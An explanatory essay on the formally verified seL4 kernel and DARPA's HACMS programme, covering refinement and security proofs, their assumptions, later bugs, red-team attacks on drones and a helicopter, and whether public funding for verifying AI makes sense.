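# HACMS and seL4: how public money paid for formal verification, and what that implies for AI

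## What are formal verification, seL4 and HACMS?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a system does what a written description requires. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the innermost software on a computer, and in 2009 a research group in Sydney made it the first kernel with such a proof for its source code. HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) was a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. From 2012 it paid researchers and companies to put verified software, including seL4, into drones, a helicopter and ground vehicles, and it hired professional hackers to attack them. Governments provided much of the money for both seL4 and HACMS, so the history of the two projects may help in deciding whether governments should also pay for proofs about artificial intelligence.

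### Testing and proving

Programmers mostly gain confidence in a program by running it on some inputs and checking the output, but this can miss bugs that appear only on inputs they did not try. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (Klein, Andronick, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a one-line program that divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Testing it with x = 4 and y = 2, then with x = 8 and y = 16, runs every line and takes both branches, which testers call full coverage. Yet the program divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0.

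A proof covers all the inputs at once. Take an array, which is a row of numbered slots in memory. Suppose a program keeps ten readings in slots 0 to 9 and lets a user ask for slot i. The memory on either side of the array holds other things, perhaps a password, so the programmer adds a bounds check: go ahead only if i < 10. A test with i = 3 returns the reading, and a test with i = 12 produces a refusal, as it should. Someone who wants a proof has to establish this instead:

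*For every integer i, if the check lets i through, then 0 ≤ i ≤ 9.*

The attempt fails, because −1 is less than 10 and there is no slot −1. Once the programmer changes the check to "0 ≤ i and i < 10", the statement follows immediately for all of the roughly 4.3 billion values that a 32-bit integer can take, without anyone having to try them. A fast computer could try them all, but two such inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and real programs take far more than two inputs.

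Small mistakes in code can do a great deal of damage. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL caused by a missing bounds check. Attackers could use it to extract secret keys from a computer running the library without leaving a trace (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, *The HACMS program*, 2017).

The italicised sentence about i is a very small specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a system is supposed to do. It is incomplete, because a program could satisfy it and still return the reading from slot 4 to a user who asked for slot 3. A proof guarantees only what the specification covers. The Sydney group specified the whole behaviour of their kernel, then proved functional correctness, meaning that every behaviour of the code is one the specification allows.

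Proofs about real software are too long for a human referee to check; the first seL4 proof ran to 200,000 lines. Researchers therefore write them in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, and Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are also widely used. The person supplies the ideas, such as which facts about the computer's memory must stay true throughout, and the assistant fills in some routine steps and rejects any step that does not follow. A small core of the assistant does the final checking. Isabelle's core is a few tens of thousands of lines, according to *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025). If that core is sound, any proof it accepts is valid however it was produced, whether by a student, a professor or an AI system.

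Proof assistants are among the most demanding of the techniques that computer scientists call formal methods. The easiest are type systems, which many programming languages include and which automatically rule out certain simple errors in code of any length. Fisher and colleagues describe a trade-off between effort and strength, in which the techniques that scale best give the weakest guarantees. Full proofs of correctness gave the strongest guarantees, but in 2017 they required people with PhD-level training and were limited to programs of around 100,000 lines. A modern car or aircraft carries much more software than that, so developers have to choose which parts to prove correct.

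### Why start with the kernel?

A processor runs code in one of two modes. Ordinary applications run in user mode, where they can use the hardware only as the operating system allows. The kernel is the software that runs in kernel mode, which has no such limits. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) calls the kernel "the most dangerous part of the system", because nothing beneath it can limit the damage from a fault in it.

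In a mainstream system this dangerous part is enormous. The Linux kernel has some 20 million lines of code because file storage, networking and the drivers for cameras, radios and other devices all run in kernel mode. Heiser estimates that it contains tens of thousands of bugs. A microkernel is designed to keep the privileged part as small as possible by moving those services into user mode, where they run like any other program. The remaining core of about 10,000 lines does little except provide isolation, the guarantee that one program cannot read or change another's data except through permitted channels.

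If a drone's camera driver runs inside a Linux kernel, an attacker who takes over the driver can take over everything, including the steering software. On a microkernel, the driver runs outside the kernel, so the same attacker gets only the camera. Heiser's group reviewed the known Linux compromises rated "critical", the most severe rating, and concluded that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical. The group builds microkernels, so it is not a neutral judge, but the mechanism behind its estimate is easy to follow.

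The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" here means that one has to rely on these parts, whether or not they deserve it. For the claim that nobody can steer the drone through its camera, the trusted computing base of the Linux version includes the camera driver and millions of other lines of code. The microkernel version leaves out the camera driver but still includes the kernel, which belongs to the trusted computing base of practically any claim about software running on that machine.

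It makes sense to prove the kernel first because it is small enough to prove and every system built on it can use the result. The kernel's proved isolation also lets engineers leave much of the remaining software unproved, provided they keep it in its own compartment. Fisher and colleagues doubted that anyone would ever prove all software fully correct, and thought most software did not need it. They proposed verifying the components that other software is built on, including kernels, compilers (which translate source code into machine instructions) and cryptographic algorithms.

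Microkernels have drawbacks. Their parts depend on one another so closely that it is hard to prove them correct one at a time. Early microkernels were also slow, because an application had to send messages to other programs for services that the kernel would otherwise have provided directly. In 1993, the computer scientist Jochen Liedtke showed with a kernel called L4, from which seL4 descends, that such messages could travel ten to twenty times faster. Isolation also confines a fault without repairing it. If the drone's steering software is badly written, the drone can crash even if the kernel works perfectly.

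### The people and the dates

seL4 came from National ICT Australia (NICTA), a research centre that Australian governments and universities funded. Its successors in Sydney were Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, and the University of New South Wales. In 2021 the original team divided again, as the seL4 Foundation's *History* relates: a research group stayed at the university, the leaders of the proof work founded a company called Proofcraft, and other members joined Kry10, a company building a platform for connected devices on top of seL4.

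DARPA started HACMS because designers could no longer count on isolation from networks or the obscurity of their software to protect embedded computers, the ones inside vehicles and machines, according to the agency's case study *HACMS*. In its call for proposals, *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), DARPA asked for software that was "functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties". Rockwell Collins, an aviation electronics company, led the team that worked on aircraft. Nextgov's *Aviation electronics firm nabs DARPA unmanned security contract* (2012) lists NICTA and the University of Minnesota among its partners. Boeing, the aircraft and weapons maker, contributed the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and Boeing engineers did most of the rebuilding of its software. Galois, a research and development firm, created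 programming languages that exclude whole classes of error and used them to rewrite much of a small drone's software.

Nearly all the detailed accounts of HACMS come from these same people. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards each managed the programme for DARPA, and Launchbury also founded Galois, as the company notes in *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA "Game Changer" Award*. They know the work better than anyone else, but they also have reasons to think well of it.

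The main events run as follows:

- **2004.** Gernot Heiser, Kevin Elphinstone and Gerwin Klein start a project to build a kernel that is both fast and formally verified.
- **29 July 2009.** The team finishes the proof of functional correctness.
- **February 2012.** DARPA publishes its call for HACMS proposals. The Rockwell Collins team has its contract by September.
- **July 2014.** NICTA and the defence contractor General Dynamics release seL4 as open source. The release includes the "formal mathematical proofs", in the words of General Dynamics (2014), as well as the code.
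- **February 2017.** The Little Bird flies from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard, while malicious software attacks its mission computer. The attack damages some subsystems and does not affect the safe operation of the aircraft, as Klein, Andronick, Kuz and colleagues (2018) report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.
- **April 2020.** Six organisations found the seL4 Foundation to give the software a neutral home.
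- **August 2026.** Proofcraft (2026) completes the proofs that seL4 enforces isolation on AArch64, the 64-bit version of the Arm processor design, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

### What is a public good?

The usual argument for spending public money on work like this is based on the economic idea of a public good. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. Street lighting meets both conditions, while bread meets neither. The word "public" refers to these conditions, not to who supplies the good.

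A market undersupplies a good when people would value it at more than it costs but nobody produces it. The entry *Public Goods* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, Sally and a radio station that costs 150. Each values the station at 100, so it is worth 200 to them together, and if they split the bill each gains 100 − 75 = 25. But if Sally pays for the station herself, Bob can listen for free and gain 100. If she refuses, paying alone would leave him at 100 − 150 = −50, so he does better to refuse too. Sally reasons the same way, so neither pays and the station isn't built. Many economists see this as a reason for governments to fund such goods through taxes. It is still hard to determine how much to raise, because people have an incentive to understate what a public good is worth to them if their answer determines their bill.

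A proof about a kernel has the first feature by nature, since a drone maker who relies on it leaves no less of it for a company that makes pacemakers. Whether it has the second depends on what the owner decides. Until July 2014 seL4 was proprietary, so its owners could turn users away. Economists would have called it a "club good", like a cinema or a sports club, which many people can share but an owner can keep others from using. The open-source release ended that control. The argument from public goods is therefore strongest for published proofs about software that many people share, and a good deal weaker for a proof about one company's private product, where the company can keep the benefit and might reasonably pay for the proof itself.

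### The question for AI

AI has begun to change the cost of proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 10 November 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, in Lean, about the code that secures the messaging service Signal. It calls formal verification "historically too expensive for most software" and suggests that AI could make it practical. If so, companies may start to buy proofs without public help, which would remove part of the case for subsidy. DARPA still thought that market was missing in June 2025, when it gathered more than 300 people from government, industry and universities to ["kickstart a new market for formal methods"], according to its report *Ushering in the new era of cyber resilience*.

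Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is already spending public money on formal methods in which AI does part of the work, through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS, has been ARIA's chief executive since February 2026, according to SXSW London's profile *Kathleen Fisher*.

Using AI to prove things about ordinary software is different from proving things about an AI system. The Sydney group could write down what correct behaviour is for a kernel, but it is much less clear what such a specification would contain for a system that answers questions in English or acts on a user's behalf. Does the record of seL4 and HACMS support spending public money on verifying AI systems?

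## What has been proved about seL4, and what do the proofs assume?

The Sydney team's 2009 functional correctness proof covers 7,500 lines of seL4's C code. Later proofs extended the result to the instructions the processor runs and to security properties. All of these proofs rest on assumptions about the hardware and about code they don't cover. Developers have found bugs in seL4 since 2009, though the project knows of none that made a theorem false.

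### From specification to code

The team described the kernel at several levels of detail and proved that each level matches the one above it. The top level is the abstract specification, which describes what every kernel operation does but not how. It leaves the choice open where several results would be acceptable. The 2010 *seL4* paper gives the scheduler as an example, the part of a kernel that decides which thread runs next. (A thread is a sequence of instructions that the processor can run, pause and resume.) The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready, or the idle thread, which does nothing.

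The executable specification, one level down, replaces "any thread" with a rule that threads of the highest priority take turns, and it adds queues to find them quickly. The team first wrote this level as a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. Operating-system developers could run programs on the prototype, and the proof engineers imported it into Isabelle.

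Below that is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed. To prove anything about it, the team defined mathematically what each C statement does, starting with memory as a function from addresses to bytes. They kept the kernel to a subset of C that these definitions could handle. In 2009 the chain of proofs went no further than the C code. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof left out the roughly 1,200 that run only at start-up, as well as 600 lines of assembly code, which programmers write directly in the processor's instructions.

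The relation between neighbouring levels is refinement: the more abstract level permits everything that the more detailed one can do. Write B(M) for the set of behaviours of a system M, where a behaviour is a sequence of states as seen from outside the kernel. Let A be the system with the abstract specification as its kernel, E the system with the executable specification and C the system with the C code. The team proved that E refines A and that C refines E, which together give

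*B(C) ⊆ B(E) ⊆ B(A).*

This inclusion is the formal statement of functional correctness. The team also proved that every kernel call finishes, which rules out a kernel that freezes at once and might otherwise satisfy such an inclusion. The systems A, E and C include the programs that run on the kernel. The model lets those programs make any change to the memory open to them, so the theorem holds even if all of them are malicious.

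A kernel has far too many behaviours for anyone to compare the sets one item at a time. The team used a method called forward simulation, which reduces the comparison to single steps. One defines a relation R between detailed states and abstract states, where R(s, σ) means roughly that σ is a correct summary of s. Then one shows:

*If R(s, σ) holds and the detailed system can step from s to s′, then the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.*

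If the starting states are related too, then by induction every run of the detailed system has a matching run of the abstract one.

### A worked example: the queue

Suppose a kernel keeps a queue of threads waiting to run. The specification treats the queue as a list. Adding a thread x turns the list [a, b, c] into [a, b, c, x], and removing a thread takes off the first one.

C has no built-in lists, so the programmer gives each thread's record a field called *next*, which holds the address of the thread behind it. Two variables, *head* and *tail*, hold the addresses of the first and last threads. To add x, the code does three things:

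1. It sets x's *next* field to null, a marker meaning that nothing follows.
2. If *head* is null, it sets *head* to x. Otherwise it sets the *next* field of the *tail* thread to x.
3. It sets *tail* to x.

The relation R requires that a walk from *head* along the *next* fields visits exactly the threads in the specification's list, in order, and then reaches null, and that *tail* holds the last thread. Suppose R holds for [a, b, c] and the kernel adds d. Thread c now points to d, and d points to null, so the walk visits a, b, c, d, as the specification requires. The same argument works for a list of any length. Removing a thread moves *head* to the next thread, so the walk no longer includes the first. If the specification had allowed the kernel to remove any thread, this code would still refine it, because always removing the first would be allowed.

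But the proof for adding a thread fails if the thread is already waiting in the queue. If b is added to [a, b, c], step 1 cuts the link from b to c, step 2 makes c point to b, and step 3 makes b the tail. The walk from *head* now visits only a and b, but the specification requires [a, b, c, b]. Thread c has dropped out of the queue and may never run again.

The programmer could add a check that the thread is not already in the queue, but this would slow the code each time it runs. Alternatively, if the kernel only ever adds the thread that was just running, it is enough to prove that the running thread is never in the queue. A fact like this, which holds every time the kernel starts or finishes its work, is called an invariant. It makes the check unnecessary, but every other function in the kernel has to preserve it, including those that wake threads, delete them or change their priority.

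The seL4 proof relies on about 80 invariants, and establishing them took 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract specification to the executable one. Some are simple, such as the invariant that no two objects overlap in memory. Others concern the kernel's records of who has access to what. Before reusing a piece of memory, the kernel must check that nothing still refers to it. Because of the invariants, it can do this with one comparison of pointers instead of a search of the whole system.

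An invariant can also fail briefly in the middle of an operation. Between steps 2 and 3 above, *tail* holds the wrong thread, and an interrupt at that moment could start other kernel code that relies on it. seL4 therefore runs with interrupts switched off except at a few chosen points, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014). If several processor cores ran kernel code at once, the same problem would arise throughout the kernel, and the team limited its proof to a single core.

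Trying to prove real code correct exposed faults much like the lost thread. The step from E to C uncovered 160 bugs, and testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16 of them. Most of the 160 were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that a programmer had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The step from A to E led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of which related to bugs in the design or its algorithms.

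### Checking the compiler's output

The compiler translates the C code into a file of machine instructions called a binary. If it makes a mistake, what was proved about the C might not hold for the binary. One remedy is to prove the compiler correct. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy did this for the core of a C compiler called CompCert, using Rocq to prove that its output behaves as the source program allows.

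The seL4 team compiles its kernel with GCC, a standard compiler that has not been proved correct. After each compilation, an automatic tool tries to prove that the resulting binary refines the C code it was compiled from. The tool passes many small logical problems to automatic solvers, so the result is not a single theorem in Isabelle, and users must trust a few more programs than they do for the higher-level proofs. The tool first worked on 32-bit Arm processors, and in 2021 the team extended it to 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design (Heiser, *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, 2021).

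### Capabilities and the security theorems

A kernel can match its specification perfectly and still fail to keep programs apart if the specification is bad. No proof can fully settle whether a specification describes the right system because, as Klein and colleagues point out, the system somebody has in mind is not a mathematical object. But it is possible to prove that a specification has particular properties people want, and the Sydney team did this for isolation.

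seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies an object, such as a stretch of memory or a message channel, and carries rights over it, such as reading or writing. The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory, and a program refers to one by its position in a table, so the program cannot forge one. Programs can make six kinds of call to the kernel. Five need a capability, and the sixth just gives up the processor. The same rule governs the memory that the kernel needs for its own records. A program must hold a capability to some free memory before it can have the kernel create a new object there. Every kernel record therefore has an identifiable owner, which the security proofs depend on.

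A drone might run two programs, one for the camera and one for steering. The designers want pictures to flow only from the camera program to the steering program, so they give the camera program a capability to write to a shared buffer and the steering program a capability to read it. An attacker then takes over the camera program.

Authority confinement means that the attacker cannot gain rights beyond those the designers planned for. Write auth(s) for the rights that capabilities confer in state s, and P for the policy, a list of all the rights that may ever exist. The theorem has the form of an invariant:

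*If auth(s) ⊆ P and the kernel moves from s to s′, then auth(s′) ⊆ P.*

The attacker can copy capabilities or divide up free memory indefinitely without ever gaining the right to write to the steering program's memory.

Integrity limits what the attacker can change with the rights he does have. The camera program can alter its own memory and the shared buffer, but not the steering program's memory or the kernel's records about the steering program. *seL4 enforces integrity* (2011) presents the proofs of both properties.

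Confidentiality means that the attacker cannot learn the drone's flight plan, which only the steering program holds. Forbidding the camera program to read the steering program's memory is not enough for this. If the two shared a pool of kernel memory, the steering program could use more of it when flying north than when flying south, and the attacker could find out how much remained. The theorem therefore compares two whole runs of the system. Write s ~ t if the states s and t look the same to the camera program and have the same thread schedule. In simplified form, the theorem for this drone is:

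*If s ~ t, and n steps lead from s to s′ and from t to t′, then s′ ~ t′.*

Suppose the flight plan points north in s and south in t, and everything else is the same. However long the drone flies, everything the camera program can see will be the same in both runs, so the attacker cannot tell which plan is real.

The general version of this theorem is called intransitive noninterference. "Intransitive" means that information may be allowed to flow from X to Y and from Y to Z without being allowed to flow directly from X to Z. *seL4 enforces integrity* describes a device that needs this distinction. The device connects a user to one of two networks at a time and must never let information pass between them. A small manager program has access to both networks. At each switch, it destroys the router, a large, untrusted copy of Linux, and starts a fresh one connected to the other network. The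 kernel theorems show that the kernel confines the router to the network it has been given, but a separate proof has to show that the manager does not misuse its access to both.

Confidentiality was harder than integrity to carry down from the abstract specification to the C code. Refinement preserves properties that can be checked on a single run, such as "this memory never changes". It does not automatically preserve properties that compare two runs, as confidentiality does. If the specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, a scheduler that picks according to a secret flight plan is a correct refinement, even though it leaks the plan. The team had to remove such choices from the specification before the theorem could hold for the code.

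Until 2026, anyone who wanted the confidentiality guarantee had to use a single schedule that gave each part of the system a fixed share of processor time for as long as the system ran. This caused trouble for users. In June 2026 Proofcraft announced a verified change that allows several preset schedules, such as a generous one during startup and a more responsive one afterwards.

All three theorems cover only flows that the policy forbids. The camera program may still put false pictures in the shared buffer, and the steering program has to cope with them. The theorems also assume that the system's capabilities match the policy from the start. For 32-bit Arm, the team proved that a start-up program sets up the capabilities as the designers described.

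### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what a user of the kernel still has to take on trust. Some of it is code. About 340 lines of assembly on Arm handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to the hardware. The 1,200 lines of start-up code remain outside the proof, as they did in 2009. There is also a gap in the treatment of virtual memory, the mechanism by which a processor translates the addresses that programs use into physical ones. The team proved a list of conditions under which the kernel's own memory behaves normally, but people drew up the list, and Isabelle cannot detect a missing condition.

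The proofs also assume that the processor works as its manual describes, but real hardware sometimes doesn't. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. The seL4 project acknowledges in its list of caveats that the kernel has no specific protection against this attack. A cosmic ray that flips a bit would invalidate the proofs' predictions in the same way.

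For the drone, the most serious assumption is about direct memory access (DMA). Many devices write data straight into memory without going through the processor, bypassing the kernel's protection. If a camera works this way, an attacker who controls its driver could make it write its next picture over the kernel. The proofs assume that no device does this. Developers can meet the assumption by leaving such devices out, by verifying their drivers, or by using hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations includes that hardware in its proof. Slides from NICTA (2013) show that the original confidentiality proof went further and assumed that DMA was disabled altogether and that device interrupts were not delivered. The claim that a captured camera driver gives an attacker "only the camera" therefore depends on how the engineers connect the camera.

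The confidentiality proof has an additional gap because its hardware model has no clock to measure how long operations take. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If the steering program's data pushes the camera program's data out of the cache, the camera program's next reads take longer, and an attacker can infer something about what the steering program did from the delay. Researchers call this a timing channel. The confidentiality theorem remains true, but it covers only information that passes through stored data.

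An experimental version of seL4 contains mechanisms, known as time protection, against timing channels. These mechanisms still have to be proved to work. *Updating L4v Invariants to Aid Time Protection Proofs* (Nair, 2025) describes an attempt to add one of the necessary invariants to the abstract specification. Work on the proofs was still going on in September 2026, when Rob Sison of the University of New South Wales presented an update, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, at the annual seL4 summit.

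The project argues that a list of assumptions is useful because a reviewer can concentrate on a few short items instead of thousands of lines of C. This is fair for the kernel's own code, but the hardware assumptions, though short, are much harder to check because a modern processor is far more complicated than seL4 and its makers do not publish the full design.

### Which versions have proofs?

Developers can build seL4 for many processors and with many optional features, but most combinations have no proof. June Andronick, who runs Proofcraft, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not give someone a verified kernel. The table draws on seL4's *Verified Configurations*, the project's caveats and the results Proofcraft announced in 2026.

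| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | yes | yes | yes (August 2026) | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes (June 2026) | no | no | no |
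| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | yes | no | no | no |
| Any processor, using several cores | no | no | no | no |

Each proof applies only to particular circuit boards and settings, and changing a setting can invalidate it. For example, the security proofs for 32-bit Arm exclude the processor's floating-point unit, which does arithmetic on fractional numbers.

The mixed-criticality configuration controls how much processor time each program may use. A car maker could use it to run braking software and a music player on the same chip without the player delaying the brakes. Proofcraft calls it the largest new feature in seL4. According to the notes for the July 2026 release, seL4 (2026), work on this proof and the one under way for 64-bit Arm found a number of the bugs that the release fixed.

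The last row of the table matters most in practice, because nearly all current phones, cars and servers have multicore processors. A team can use seL4 on one core or accept an unverified kernel on all of them. The project has begun work on a compromise that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, with its own share of memory. Each copy would be close to the kernel that has already been verified.

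### Bugs found since 2009

The seL4 team wrote in its own paper that a verification like this "is not an absolute guarantee". A 2009 news item, passed on by a member of the Secure Coding mailing list, was less careful and credited the team with proving that a kernel was "100 per cent bug-free and therefore immune to crashes and failures".

On its proofs page, the seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, and small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. In a Hacker News discussion of Heiser's introduction to seL4, a user called ryao disputed the claim about verified code, writing that developers had found a memory corruption flaw in spite of the proof. The user linked to GitHub pull request 243, which corrected the kernel, and pull request 453, which corrected the proof to match.

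The flaw affected a call that a program uses to ask for the physical address of a page of memory. The kernel wrote a reply and then overwrote the register that describes it, so the program received a garbled message. According to seL4's change log, eight other operations had the same mistake. The page-address call was part of configurations with a proof, but the proof did not rule out the mistake because the specification was wrong too, not because an assumption about the hardware failed. In a note on the correction, Klein (2021), in *aspec*, wrote that the old specification "correctly modeled the currently wrong behaviour in C". The theorem was therefore true before the correction, and it was still true afterward, once Barry and Klein (2022), in *refine+crefine*, had redone the affected proofs.

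Several people in the discussion defended seL4 by saying that the code had followed its specification. Ryao replied that a bridge which collapses has still failed, even if the builders followed the plans exactly. Likewise, a correct theorem doesn't help a user who receives a garbled message. However, the overwritten register belonged to the program that had made the call. The flaw did not give one program access to another's memory, and the security theorems, which rule out such access, were unaffected. The project's statement about defects is accurate if "defect" means a departure from the specification, but its remark that "nothing has gone wrong" in the 10,000 lines of verified code is too strong.

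Other bugs involved behaviour that the proofs assume rather than verify. The 2026 release notes describe a critical one in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm without virtual-machine support, including the verified configurations. A program could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer in use, because the C code did not check that the page was still in use. The proof did not reveal this because it assumes that cache operations have no effect on the kernel, which made the check unnecessary in the model. To trigger the crash, the program needed an unusual set of capabilities that the standard toolkits for building seL4 systems do not grant. In a less serious bug, the kernel failed to preserve a register when switching between threads, so in rare cases one thread could overwrite a value that another was about to read.

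The worst bug in the same release was in a version without a proof. On x86 processors, a malicious virtual machine working with a malicious program that managed it could run any code with the kernel's full privileges, which is the kind of attack the proofs exclude. Earlier, in 2024, the project had fixed a crash in the unverified multicore version, where the kernel followed a null pointer, another error that the functional correctness proof rules out. Both bugs were in code that experienced kernel programmers wrote for a small system with a strict review process. Commercial microkernels without proofs have also had critical vulnerabilities, as Heiser notes in the 2026 article *seL4*, so small size alone does not explain seL4's record.

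CompCert has a similar history. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes how researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Every compiler they tested except CompCert had bugs in its middle end, the part that rearranges a program to make it faster. CompCert's proof covered that part, and they found no bugs there after about six years of processor time. They did find errors in CompCert's front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time, and in the mathematical description of one processor's instructions. The description omitted a limit on the size of a number, so CompCert sometimes produced an instruction with a number too large to fit. This was a false assumption about the hardware, like the one about the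 cache in seL4.

The study gives seL4's claims some independent support, since the researchers had no stake in CompCert and were trying to break it. It is less informative about errors like the garbled reply, because C has an international standard that thousands of people have read and argued over. Compiler developers therefore start with a fairly good idea of correct behaviour, while the designers of a new kernel have to write the specification themselves. The seL4 project still tests its verified code, partly to find out whether the specification describes what the developers meant.

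## How did HACMS work, and did its vehicles withstand attack?

DARPA paid professional hackers to attack the HACMS vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt the software. Before the rebuild, the hackers easily took control of both the quadcopter and the helicopter. Afterward, they had weeks, full documentation and all the source code, but could not disrupt the flight of either vehicle. But by then the researchers had changed nearly everything about the software, and much of what they added had not been formally verified.

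### The design of the programme

HACMS ran from August 2012 to April 2017 in three phases of about 18 months each. At the end of each phase, the researchers handed working vehicles to the red team, the hired hackers. Fisher and colleagues explain that the red team checked both how hard each vehicle was to break into and whether it still did its job. Without the second check, the researchers could have secured a drone by removing its radio.

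The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. The Air Team had an open-source quadcopter, which anyone in the programme could study and change, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter whose software only Boeing engineers could see. Researchers tried their tools on the quadcopter, and the Boeing engineers then applied them to the helicopter. This let DARPA use a real military aircraft without showing universities its source code. It also tested whether people who had not invented the tools could use them. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the Air Team's final report, lists this among the goals.

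HACMS assumed an attacker who knew everything about a vehicle, including how its designers had worked, but had no physical access to it. The programme concentrated on remote attacks because someone who finds a way in by radio can attack many vehicles at once over a wide area, while a saboteur has to reach each one. It also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

The red team had inside knowledge of the vehicles. Its members took part in design meetings, according to Fisher in *DARPA’s HACMS Program*. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, call them "friendly adversaries" who reported problems so that the builders could fix them in the next version. Attackers with this much knowledge are more dangerous than outsiders, but the builders also benefited from their advice. For example, Boeing added a component to the helicopter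 to check the ground station's identity, partly because of what the red team found in its first assessment.

The Air Team's project cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney group that built seL4. The money paid for work by Rockwell Collins, Trustworthy Systems, Galois, Boeing and the University of Minnesota. The whole programme, including the ground vehicles, cost about $60 million, according to press reports.

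### The first attacks

The red team began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles. By February 2013 it had broken into and taken control of every unmodified research vehicle.

The hackers took over the quadcopter easily. Its radio link had no encryption, so they could connect to it in flight and make it ignore its operator. They then crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. Fisher and colleagues were not surprised, since the manufacturer had probably worried more about owners losing control of the quadcopter than about someone hacking it.

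The helicopter had a flight computer, which kept it in the air, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground station, managed the camera and sent navigation commands to the flight computer. The mission computer ran a single application of about 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. Cofer and colleagues report that the red team broke into this computer within an hour, through configuration and memory errors in components from other suppliers. The hackers then moved from the mission computer to the flight computer, and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident that this could not happen.

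### Phase 1: a safer language

The Air Team first rebuilt the quadcopter, which it renamed the SMACCMcopter. The original software was a single block of code that had no security and ran without an operating system. The team moved the software to a slightly more powerful processor and replaced it piece by piece. Galois wrote most of the new code in its own language, Ivory.

Ivory programs compile to C, the usual language for small embedded computers, but Ivory leaves out the features of C that most often lead to security holes. Programmers cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses, and a reference always points to an existing object. An array's length is part of its type, so the compiler can restrict an index into the array of ten readings described earlier to the range 0 to 9, and no request can reach the password stored next to it.

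This makes a program safe without making it correct. When a programmer converts an ordinary number to an index, Ivory wraps it around, so a request for slot 12 in a ten-slot array returns the reading in slot 2. Rockwell Collins reports that Boeing's engineers found this could cause "subtle and hard to find logic errors". Such a program would meet the specification in the first section, that any index it lets through lies between 0 and 9, but the user would still get the wrong reading.

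Ivory protected individual functions, but a drone runs many tasks at once, such as reading sensors, decoding messages and driving motors. At first the programmers connected these tasks with handwritten C, which brought back the errors that Ivory was supposed to prevent. Galois therefore built a second language, Tower, in about four months of one engineer's time. A programmer lists the tasks and the channels between them, and Tower generates the connecting code. It also produces a model of the system's design that other tools can analyse.

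By the end of the phase, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of this high-assurance code, out of roughly 100,000 in all. It could keep itself stable and hold its altitude and heading, but the team had rebuilt only about 80% of its ability to follow a route by GPS. The Air Team reported proofs of three properties of the whole system:

- The software is memory-safe, meaning that it never reads or writes memory it should not.
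- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or does not come from an authenticated sender.
- Any authentic, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motors.

The second property blocks the attack used in the 2013 takeover. The third rules out a quadcopter that is secure because it ignores all messages. However, the third property covers only messages that arrive, and an attacker can block them by jamming the radio.

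The red team then had six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, to find a way to disrupt the quadcopter by radio, but found none. A penetration tester at DARPA said the quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

seL4 had no part in this result. The quadcopter's processor lacked the hardware that a kernel needs to keep programs apart, so the team used eChronos, a much smaller operating system from the Sydney group that offers no isolation. What defeated the hackers in Phase 1 was the combination of authenticated messages and code written in a safer language.

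### Phase 2: attackers on board

Few manufacturers can afford to rewrite all their software, so in Phase 2 the researchers made the quadcopter more realistic by adding insecure software. They gave it a separate mission computer, like the helicopter's, and ran seL4 on it with two partitions. One partition held the critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground station. The other held an ordinary copy of Linux, with a program for processing camera images and direct access to the camera and Wi-Fi drivers.

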